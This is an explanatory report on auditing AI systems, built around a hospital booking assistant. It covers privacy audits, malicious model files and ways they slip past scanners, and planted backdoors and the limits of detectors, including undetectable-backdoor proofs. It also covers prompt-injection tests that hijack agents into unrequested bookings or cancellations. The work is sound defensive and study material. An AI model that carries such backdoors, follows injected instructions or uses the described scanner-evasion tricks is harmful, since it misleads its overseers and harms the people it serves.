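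Instead of releasing a model trained on private data, some companies release artificial data that the model generated. This helps, but the artificial data can still reveal private information. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a model on emails from the energy company Enron, had it write 100,000 new ones and trained a second model on those. By testing the second model, they could often tell which canaries had been among the original emails, and they could reconstruct some of those canaries. The generated files therefore belong in the data inventory.

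### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. It is the clearest case of what testing can establish, because the claim is exact enough to refute. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

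P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of a result. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and with ε = 3 it is about 20. Delta (δ) is a small extra change in probability allowed beyond that factor, often set at 0.00001. Developers usually enforce these limits with DP-SGD, which caps the influence of each example at every training step and then adds random noise. They calculate ε from the amount of noise and the number of steps.

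To turn the definition into a test, let S be all the models for which an attacker would guess that a certain patient's record was in the training data. If the record was there, the probability of S is the true positive rate. If it was not, the probability of S is the false positive rate. The definition then becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

which *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) rearranges as ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR). Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%, and δ is close to zero. Then ε is at least ln(0.20 / 0.01) = ln 20, or about 3.0. A developer who promised ε = 1 has broken the promise, because ε = 1 would have allowed a true positive rate of at most 2.7%.

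The two rates are estimates, so a careful auditor uses the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. If the figures came from 1,000 separately trained models with the record and 1,000 without it, the bound at 95% confidence falls from 3.0 to about 2.3, which still refutes ε = 1.

The same result is consistent with a guarantee of ε = 4 but does not confirm it, because the guarantee covers every attack and every pair of datasets, and the auditor has tried only one attack on one pair. Only a proof can cover the rest, and it applies only if the software does what the proof assumes. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) both warn that the software sometimes does not. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that even a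 cryptographic certificate can mislead, using training data they had designed to pass the audit.

An auditor should also ask what counts as one record. If the hospital's contractor treats each message as a record and promises ε = 0.5, a patient who wrote 20 messages may have only the weaker guarantee of ε = 10, because the simplest general bound multiplies ε by the number of records that patient contributed.

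### The bug behind a claimed epsilon of 0.21

The classic demonstration is *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022), which examined a new training method called Backpropagation Clipping. The method's developers reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, about 30 times better than the previous state of the art.

Tramèr and colleagues took one image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and stamped a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and another 100,000 on the same dataset plus this image. They guessed that a model had been trained on the image if its error on the image was below a threshold chosen using separate models. The guess was right for 4,922 of the models trained on the image and wrong for 174 of those trained without it. If the claim had been true, they should have correctly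 identified only about 215 of the 100,000 models trained on the image.

After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The code divided by the number of examples in a batch once too often, so it added far too little noise. The developers acknowledged the error and began fixing it. Tramèr and colleagues calculated that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. They also noted that a failure to expose the problem with their image would not have confirmed that the method was private.

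### Audits of language models in 2025 and 2026

Training a large language model 1,000 times for an audit is too expensive, so auditors insert many canaries in a single training run and guess which ones went in, using a version of the bound adapted to this design. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) were the first to get a useful result this way for a language model when the auditor sees only the finished model's outputs, in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*. They created 1,000 canaries, inserted half and made 100 guesses. With their best canaries, they found that ε was at least about 1 for versions of GPT-2 trained with a theoretical ε of 4.

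The results depended mostly on the choice of canary. Developers had generally used random tokens, which gave Panda and colleagues a lower bound of zero at 99% confidence in all four of their main comparisons. Their own canaries ended in new tokens that appeared nowhere else in the data. On a small Qwen model without differential privacy, these canaries raised the true positive rate from 4.2% to 49.6% at a false positive rate of 1%. A developer who tested only with random tokens would have concluded that the model memorised little.

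A lower bound of 1 on ε falls far short of verifying a theoretical value of 4. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have shown only that ε was at least 2.99, so this design could not have refuted the claim of 4, however badly the training had gone wrong. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* illustrates the same problem. Its membership scores for the Llama model were 0.493, 0.495 and 0.491 at ε = 3, 5 and 8, so a buyer could not have used the test to find out that a model sold as ε = 3 had been trained at ε = 8.

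Mitchell and colleagues produced stronger canaries in 2026. They used a language model to write invented company emails and raised its randomness setting, which made the text odd enough to stand out but close enough to real emails for the audited model to learn. They tested the canaries on a model trained with so little noise that its formal privacy guarantee was practically meaningless. Some of the new canaries crossed the level they considered worrying, a true positive rate of 75% at a false positive rate of 25%, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. Every earlier type of canary stayed below that level, so an auditor using only those would have passed the model. They call low measured leakage a "necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private.

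Auditors can also err in the other direction and report a violation that did not happen. They often try many thresholds and publish the one that gives the highest ε, which rewards lucky noise. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated this practice and found that bounds with a stated 5% risk of being too high were too high up to 19.4% of the time. They then reran the main experiments of six earlier papers, five of which had used the faulty method. For those five, valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower. None of the six experiments involved a language model, but the error can occur in any audit of this kind. Some of the results for image classifiers were:

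| What the auditor could see | Theoretical ε | Lower bound, best threshold picked afterwards | Valid lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every training step | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Every training step | 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |
| Final model only | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Final model only | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

At high values of ε, audits of image classifiers can come close to the theoretical figure under favourable conditions. Nobody has matched this for a language model audited only from the outside. An auditor can make a simple correction by setting the threshold in advance or, like Tramèr and colleagues, choosing it on data not used in the final calculation.

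Canaries have to be inserted before training, so the hospital can no longer add them to release 3.2. Rossi and colleagues instead used random strings that already occur in training data. They fine-tuned small Pythia models on 197 such strings with differential privacy, and tested whether each model ranked the real string above newly generated ones. If the hospital's old messages contain random booking references, its auditor could mix each real reference with 31 new ones. A model that had memorised nothing would rank the real one first about 3% of the time, and one trained with ε = 3 could do so at most 39% of the time on average. The new references must follow the same pattern as the real ones, including any clinic code or date, because Rossi and colleagues found that mismatched strings produced false alarms.

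## Checking that the model has not been tampered with

An attacker can tamper with a model by hiding a program in its file, by swapping the file for another, or by training the model to misbehave when given a particular input. Ordinary security methods deal fairly well with hidden programs and swapped files, but no existing method can rule out hidden behaviour in a large model.

The hospital's integrity claim was that its servers ran only the approved weights file and that no single contractor could replace it. That claim could be true even if a contractor had built a backdoor into the file before the hospital approved it.

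### Whether the file is safe to open

Saving a model writes the objects in a program's memory to a file, and loading the file rebuilds them. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can include calls to named Python functions. An attacker can name a function that runs system commands. The commands then run as soon as someone loads the model, with all the access that person's program has. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, usually saves models in a format that contains a pickle.

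Safetensors is a format that holds the weights and no executable instructions. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an audit of the software that reads and writes it. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues carried out the audit for Trail of Bits and reported it in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (2023). The work took two weeks, according to Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023). EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the results allowed all three organisations to move towards using the format by default. A supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* calls Safetensors a de facto standard for distributing open-weight models.

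The safetensors format removes one route of attack, but it does not prevent tampering with the weights, so a backdoored model can arrive as a valid safetensors file. A download may also include scripts or a second copy of the model in an older format.

Many people still load other formats and rely on scanners to catch malicious files. Most scanners read a file without running it and compare the functions it calls with a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can use a function that is not on the list. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a test file that wrote to the disk through a less common Python library, which the scanner ModelScan did not flag. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports attacks on the Keras and Skops formats. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, detected none of them and classified even a malicious pickle as "not a pickle".

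Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, present ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model in an isolated process, records the model's system calls, and flags harmful sequences, such as reading a password file and then sending data to an outside address. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave its author remote control of any computer that loaded it, and people had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before ModelShield detected it.

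Ali and Case ran four existing scanners on the same 41 models, and on an older collection of test files:

| Scanner | Share of the 41 malicious models detected | Malicious test files detected (of 84) | Harmless test files wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 56% | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 80% | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 93% | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 100%, because it chose the 41 | 47 | 0 |

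ModelScan detected 89% of the malicious test files but only 29% of the 41 malicious models found in circulation, so a buyer who relied on the test result would have overestimated its detection rate on real models threefold. The 29% may itself be too high, because the 41 exclude any malicious models that ModelShield also missed.

Running the model can also miss malicious files. Of the 37 test files that ModelShield missed, 23 did nothing harmful when run, for instance because they only printed a message. Four needed Windows, and five needed software that was not installed. An attacker could therefore write a program that waits until it recognises the hospital's servers. Compressing a malicious file with the common tool gzip got it past all four of the other scanners.

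The auditor should ask for the model file in safetensors format, and open files in any other format only on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network connection. A clean scan is a reason to continue the audit, but does not justify loading the file on a live server.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

A hash, the digital fingerprint mentioned earlier, is a short string calculated from a file's contents. With a modern hash function, changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. If the hash of the file on the hospital's server matches the hash recorded at approval, the file is identical to the approved one.

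A signature also shows who approved the file. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived secret key with a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's login, and records each signature in a public log. Under the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, a signature covers the hashes of all the files in a model's folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking the signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. A signature protects a model only if it is checked, so an auditor should ask to see the server reject an altered file.

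Provenance records describe how a file came to exist. Under SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, a record identifies who or what built the file and lists the instructions, settings and component hashes (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, 2026). A bill of materials lists the components. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that SLSA records, bills of materials and Sigstore do not show which site distributed the file.

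Developers commonly sign a model's weights but not the templates and configuration files that determine how software presents a conversation to the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through those unsigned files. Signing and checking the whole release would prevent it. At the hospital, the auditor should hash the system prompt and tool permissions as well as the weights, because the release consists of all three.

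A signature also stops applying when someone changes the model legitimately. Engineers often quantize a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the result a "verifiability gap". *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every round of fine-tuning or quantization requires new hashes and signatures. If the hospital approved the full model and runs a quantized copy, the hashes will differ even if nobody has tampered with the model. The auditor then has to repeat the conversion and compare the results, or treat the copy as a new model.

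None of these checks tests how the model behaves. If the contractor trains a backdoor into the model before signing it, the signature is still valid and the provenance record may be completely accurate.

### The build and release path

An intruder who controls the process that produces the approved file does not need to swap it. The auditor therefore traces the file back from the live server and checks who could change the output of each step.

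One way to tamper with a model is through the outside libraries that its training program installs. There may be hundreds of them, and an attacker who takes over one can run code on the training machine. The compromise of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, showed that this can happen. The auditor checks that the hospital and its contractor pin each library to an exact version and hash, so that a new release cannot be installed unnoticed.

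The pipeline is the set of programs that trains, converts and publishes the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes how weak separation between customers let researchers at Wiz access private models on Hugging Face and private AI files belonging to customers of the software company SAP. It also cites press reports that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code. Checks on outsiders would not stop an intern, who already has a valid login.

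Anyone who holds a publishing key can release files under its owner's name. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in December 2023 the security company Lasso found exposed keys to more than 600 accounts, including some at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Other researchers impersonated the bot that converts models on Hugging Face to safetensors, a safer file format. They could then propose changes, including replacement files, to any model whose owner trusted the bot.

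The auditor can test the second half of the hospital's integrity claim directly by signing in with a contractor's account and trying to publish a harmless altered file to a test server set up like the live one. If the server accepts the file without a second person's approval, the claim is false. If the server rejects it, the auditor still needs a list of every other account and key that can publish.

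### Whether users get the audited model

An auditor with access to the hospital's servers can hash the file each one loads. To cover January to June, the auditor also needs hashes that the servers recorded at each restart, in a log that the contractor could not edit.

Many companies rent a model through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers over the internet. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might, deliberately or not, serve something other than the advertised model, such as a smaller model from the same family, a quantized or fine-tuned version, or a different model altogether. A security audit of the advertised model would provide little evidence about the one customers are actually using.

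To check whether an API serves the open-weight model it advertises, an auditor can run a copy of that model and calculate how likely it would have been to write each answer the API returned. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies two difficulties with this test. A provider may use a different model for only some requests. If it does so for 2% of them, 500 test prompts will draw only about ten substituted answers. Honest providers also choose their own randomness settings, hidden system prompts and serving software, usually without documenting them, so an honest service can appear to be using a different model.

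*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) concludes that methods relying only on outputs often have limited robustness against realistic substitution. This fits the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, in which probes given only the final prediction detected swapped answers no better than chance. A provider that recognises the auditor's account could also serve the auditor the genuine model and everybody else a cheaper one. Output tests can therefore catch a careless provider, but auditors need evidence from a provider's servers to certify that it is honest.

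### How a backdoor gets into a model

Suppose the contractor wants the hospital's assistant to cancel appointments on command. The contractor picks a trigger, say the phrase "blue heron Tuesday", and mixes examples in which a message containing the phrase leads to a cancellation with thousands of ordinary messages. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on all the examples, so the model learns both the hospital's normal routine and the exception. The hospital's tests do not contain the phrase, so the assistant passes them. Months later, someone sends a message containing the phrase, and the assistant cancels an appointment.

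Ordinary quality tests are poor at detecting backdoors. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports backdoors in tool-using agents that worked in more than 94% of attempts in every configuration tested, while the agents' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. Triggers of two or three words activated the backdoors by accident in fewer than 0.3% of ordinary queries.

An outsider can attempt the same thing by publishing web pages that a developer later collects as training data. Researchers used to assume the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

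The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models had about 20 tokens of training text per weight. The other half, drawn only from the two smaller sizes, had half or double that amount. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

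The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and the increases exceeded 200. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only about one in 620,000 training tokens, so an auditor who reads a random sample of the training data is very unlikely to find them.

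Producing gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm, and nobody has repeated the full experiment on a model as large as those that leading companies sell. But Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of examples in two other tests. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it, so a developer cannot rely on later training to remove a backdoor.

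### How well detectors find backdoors

The largest test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. Research teams submitted detection software, which NIST ran offline on clean and backdoored models the teams had not seen.

Two methods of detecting tampering performed best: weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but works much less well on large models and usually needs clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method.

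The detector BAIT achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on one set of language models. It works on backdoors that always produce the same sentence. Training on that sentence makes each of its words a strong predictor of the next, so BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. A backdoor that makes an assistant write subtly insecure code, in different words each time, would not create a fixed continuation for BAIT to find.

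The TrojAI evaluators then took four detectors with perfect scores and ran them on 12 language models whose backdoors were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier test on question-answering models, where the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is worrying because an attacker who can try a trigger a hundred times does not need it to work every time.

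Reese and colleagues also found that detectors were often fitted too closely to one round of the competition, and that many were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents, or language models with more than about seven billion weights.

Work published later in 2026 shows similar strengths and weaknesses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Trigger in the Haystack, a Microsoft scanner that prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its poisoned training examples and then searches them for triggers. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's first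 step on a backdoor triggered by a topic, Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

Detectors also raise false alarms. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged two of six clean models because those two had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the measurements removed both errors. In a small test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner identified all three backdoored models but also rated all five clean ones suspicious, so a client would learn almost nothing from a "suspicious" rating. Before using a detector, the hospital's auditor should test it on clean models fine-tuned with the contractor's settings and on copies with planted backdoors.

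Finding a phrase that makes a model misbehave does not prove that anyone planted it. TrojAI's evaluators found that clean models learn shortcuts from their data that act like triggers, and *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that jailbreaks also work on clean models. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor tied to certain politicians' names also responded to other prominent US political figures, so a tester could set off a backdoor of this kind without guessing the exact trigger.

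### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better detectors may never catch all tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key and charges applicants to tell them how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

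In the formal version, honest training produces a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest trainer produces a classifier *g* and a secret key. For any input *x*, the key lets its holder quickly calculate a very similar input *x′* for which

g(x′) = −g(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *T* gives nearly the same results on both classifiers:

| P[T(g) = "backdoored"] − P[T(h) = "backdoored"] | ≈ 0

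A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The difference has to shrink faster than any such power grows, so repeating the test does not help.

If an auditor can only query a model, the trainer can hide a backdoor in it that the auditor cannot feasibly detect. This holds for any model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The trainer adds a signature check to the classifier, which then reverses its answer if certain digits of the input form a valid signature of the rest, and otherwise behaves exactly as before. To find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, the auditor would have to forge a signature. The guarantee does not apply to an auditor who can inspect the model, since the signature check might be visible in it.

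With full access, *T* gets the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer claims to have used. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that tampering can be undetectable in this setting for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The trainer runs the standard algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the altered numbers from honest ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. One version relies on the hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other on the hardness of finding a hidden pattern in random data.

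The full-access proof does not cover the hospital's language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that extending it to arbitrary networks relies on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. But the theory is advancing. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turned one of the original constructions into working code, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors in deeper networks that an auditor could not detect even with unlimited computing power.

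The theorem shows that some backdoors are undetectable, but most attackers could not plant one. Someone who posts poisoned web pages controls neither the code nor the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on attackers who work only through the labels of training examples, meaning the responses the model learns to give. If training can teach a model to recognise a trigger from a certain number of examples, a defender with the same number of examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this.

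Kaneko's proof is of limited help to an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor. It applies when the defender has full access to the model and many inputs already marked as triggers or non-triggers, but this auditor has no marked triggers. The proof is about working out the rule behind a known backdoor, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that one exists. It is more useful after an attack, when the logs contain examples of triggers.

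The contractor, by contrast, trained the model and so is the kind of attacker the 2022 theorem describes. If the hospital's auditor can only send queries, no number of clean answers will rule out a signature-based backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

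The method builds on an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n*, so that results wrap around like the hours on a clock, and it gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, have the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. The inputs to these three additions look random, so the chance of any error is at most about 45%. Since this is below half, repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if nobody knows which inputs give wrong answers.

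A backdoored model is accurate on most inputs and wrong on the few that the attacker chooses. If the correct answer is a linear function of the input, an auditor can calculate its value at a suspicious input from its values at other, randomly chosen inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues query the model at those inputs and combine the answers. The attacker controls the suspicious input but not the random ones, which almost never trigger the backdoor. The defence needs only query access, and it works even on backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

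The proofs apply only when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, meaning they are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function. The last class includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few features. A credit score might follow such a pattern, but nobody has shown that the right reply to a patient's message does. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. They also show that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about the data.

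For large models, practical removal methods lack such guarantees. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a method for language models that works only after someone has identified the trigger. In one TrojAI experiment on language classifiers, a team used the triggers it had recovered to cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can keep trying would still succeed before long. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal without harming normal performance remains unsolved.

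Because the hospital knows which open-weight model the contractor started from, it can also download that model again and repeat the fine-tuning on its own machines, with its own random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that clients supply the random numbers themselves, because their full-access backdoors depend on the attacker controlling them. Repeating the training would also discard anything the contractor had written directly into the weights. It would not remove a backdoor already in the original model, and if the contractor had slipped poisoned messages into the training data, the hospital would train that backdoor in again.

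## Attacking the model and reading a clean result

The hospital's behaviour claim is that instructions hidden in a referral letter lead to an unrequested booking, change or cancellation in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. To test it, the auditor has to write such letters and give them to the assistant. Unlike a search for backdoors, this kind of test covers any input that makes the model misbehave, whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

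### Running the test

The auditor first sets the goals, which are the outcomes that count as a successful attack. For the hospital, these are an extra booking, a moved appointment and a cancelled one. Each goal needs its own count because an average can hide the result that matters most. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from CAISI, a centre within NIST, reports an average attack success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks for an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was high for running a malicious program and low for stealing the user's files, though both would do serious damage.

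Next, the auditor can try published attacks and then write new ones for this assistant. CAISI's testers developed their attacks on a random subset of tasks and measured them on other tasks, so no attack was tuned to the task used to measure it. The auditor should also submit harmless letters. If the assistant moves appointments after reading those too, it has an ordinary fault, and counting those changes as successful attacks would inflate the attack success rate.

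The auditor then needs a rule for judging each attempt. At the hospital this is fairly easy, because the auditor can check whether an appointment in the booking system changed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested web-browsing agents in a similar way. They defined success in advance, ran each agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment with the tools and data it needed), checked its answer and any changes to the data, and reset the sandbox before the next attempt. Asking a model whether a page contains an attack cannot replace such a test, because in 74% of the cases where a model followed a hidden instruction, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in a separate test.

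When the goal is a harmful answer rather than an action, testers often use another language model as the judge, and its mistakes distort the result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

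TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each system. The auditor should therefore read a sample of the transcripts, including some that the judge marked as failures.

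The auditor runs each attack on a language model several times because the model's outputs vary. When CAISI's testers tried each of their five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If an image classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, the auditor varies the picture instead, for example by changing the angle or lighting.

Finally, the auditor records what someone else would need to repeat the test: the release, the system prompt, the tool permissions, the randomness setting, the number of attempts, the rule for success and what the testers knew about the defences. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often defined their success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the accompanying code. Readers can seldom correct for this unless the testers kept very detailed logs.

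### One attempt or many

An attack success rate can mean the share of single attempts that work, or the share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once in *n* attempts. If every attempt independently has a chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had used that number when it compared two jailbreaking methods. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the study allowed the higher-scoring method 392 responses per request and the other only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a Llama 2 model each request from a published set of 160 supposedly harmful ones, some of which they considered harmless, 50 times at a high randomness setting. Without any jailbreak, 83% of the requests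 produced at least one response that counted as a success.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds only if all *k* attempts succeed. This suits cases where the attacker gets one chance and needs the attack to be reliable. An outsider can send the hospital many letters, so the hospital should count each goal the attacker reaches at least once.

The formula can also mislead because some goals are much easier than others. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on each of CAISI's five tasks, 25 attempts per task would almost certainly have produced a success on all five, and the average would have been close to 100% instead of 80%. On at least one task, the attack must have failed nearly every time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by giving each harmful request its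 own success rate when predicting the result of many attempts from a few.

### What zero successes can show

Failed attacks cannot prove that a model lacks a weakness, however many are tried, even though one successful attack would prove that the weakness exists. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental asymmetry.

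Failed attempts can still give a statistical upper bound on how often an attack works. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is (1 − p)^300, which is about 0.049 for *p* = 1%. If the true rate were higher than 1%, 300 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can report 1% as a 95% upper confidence bound. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

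An attack success rate of 1% is still high if the attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of success in 100 tries at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 2.0% |

The hospital's claim allows some successes, so a single one would not refute it. In a test of 300 attempts, zero successes would support "fewer than 1 in 100" at 95% confidence, and seven or more would refute it. One to six would neither support nor refute it. To support the claim despite one success, an auditor would need about 470 attempts.

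These figures are correct only if the judge detects every successful attack. If it misses half of them, 300 recorded failures support an upper bound of 2% rather than 1%.

The attempts also have to be independent. An auditor who writes ten letters and sends each one 30 times has made 300 attempts but tried only ten letters. If all ten fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar letters that would work is 26%. Repeating a letter shows only how reliably the assistant resists that letter, so the auditor needs many different letters as well as repeats.

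### How likely a flaw is after a clean test

A client usually wants to know how likely it is that the system has a serious flaw, given that the test found none. The answer depends on how common such flaws were to begin with and how good the test is at finding them. Bayes' rule combines the two. If *f* is the chance of a flaw before the test and *d* is the chance that the test would find it, then the chance that a flaw remains after a clean result is

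f × (1 − d) / [f × (1 − d) + (1 − f)]

If 200 of 1,000 systems have a serious flaw, *f* is 20%. A test that detects 60% of flaws and raises no false alarms catches 120 of the flawed systems and passes the other 80, along with all 800 sound ones. Of the 880 systems that pass, 80 are flawed, or 9%. A test that detects only 10% of flaws, also with no false alarms, catches 20 flawed systems and passes 180, so 180 of the 980 systems that pass are flawed, or 18%. Passing the second test therefore reduces a system's estimated risk only from 20% to 18%.

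Audit reports seldom include a detection rate, but an auditor can estimate one by running the test on systems with known weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, human testers collectively succeeded every time, and an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time. A fixed set of attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios that the humans broke. If the hospital's test detected 69% of flaws, a clean result would lower the risk from 20% to about 7%, but if it detected none, the risk would stay at 20%.

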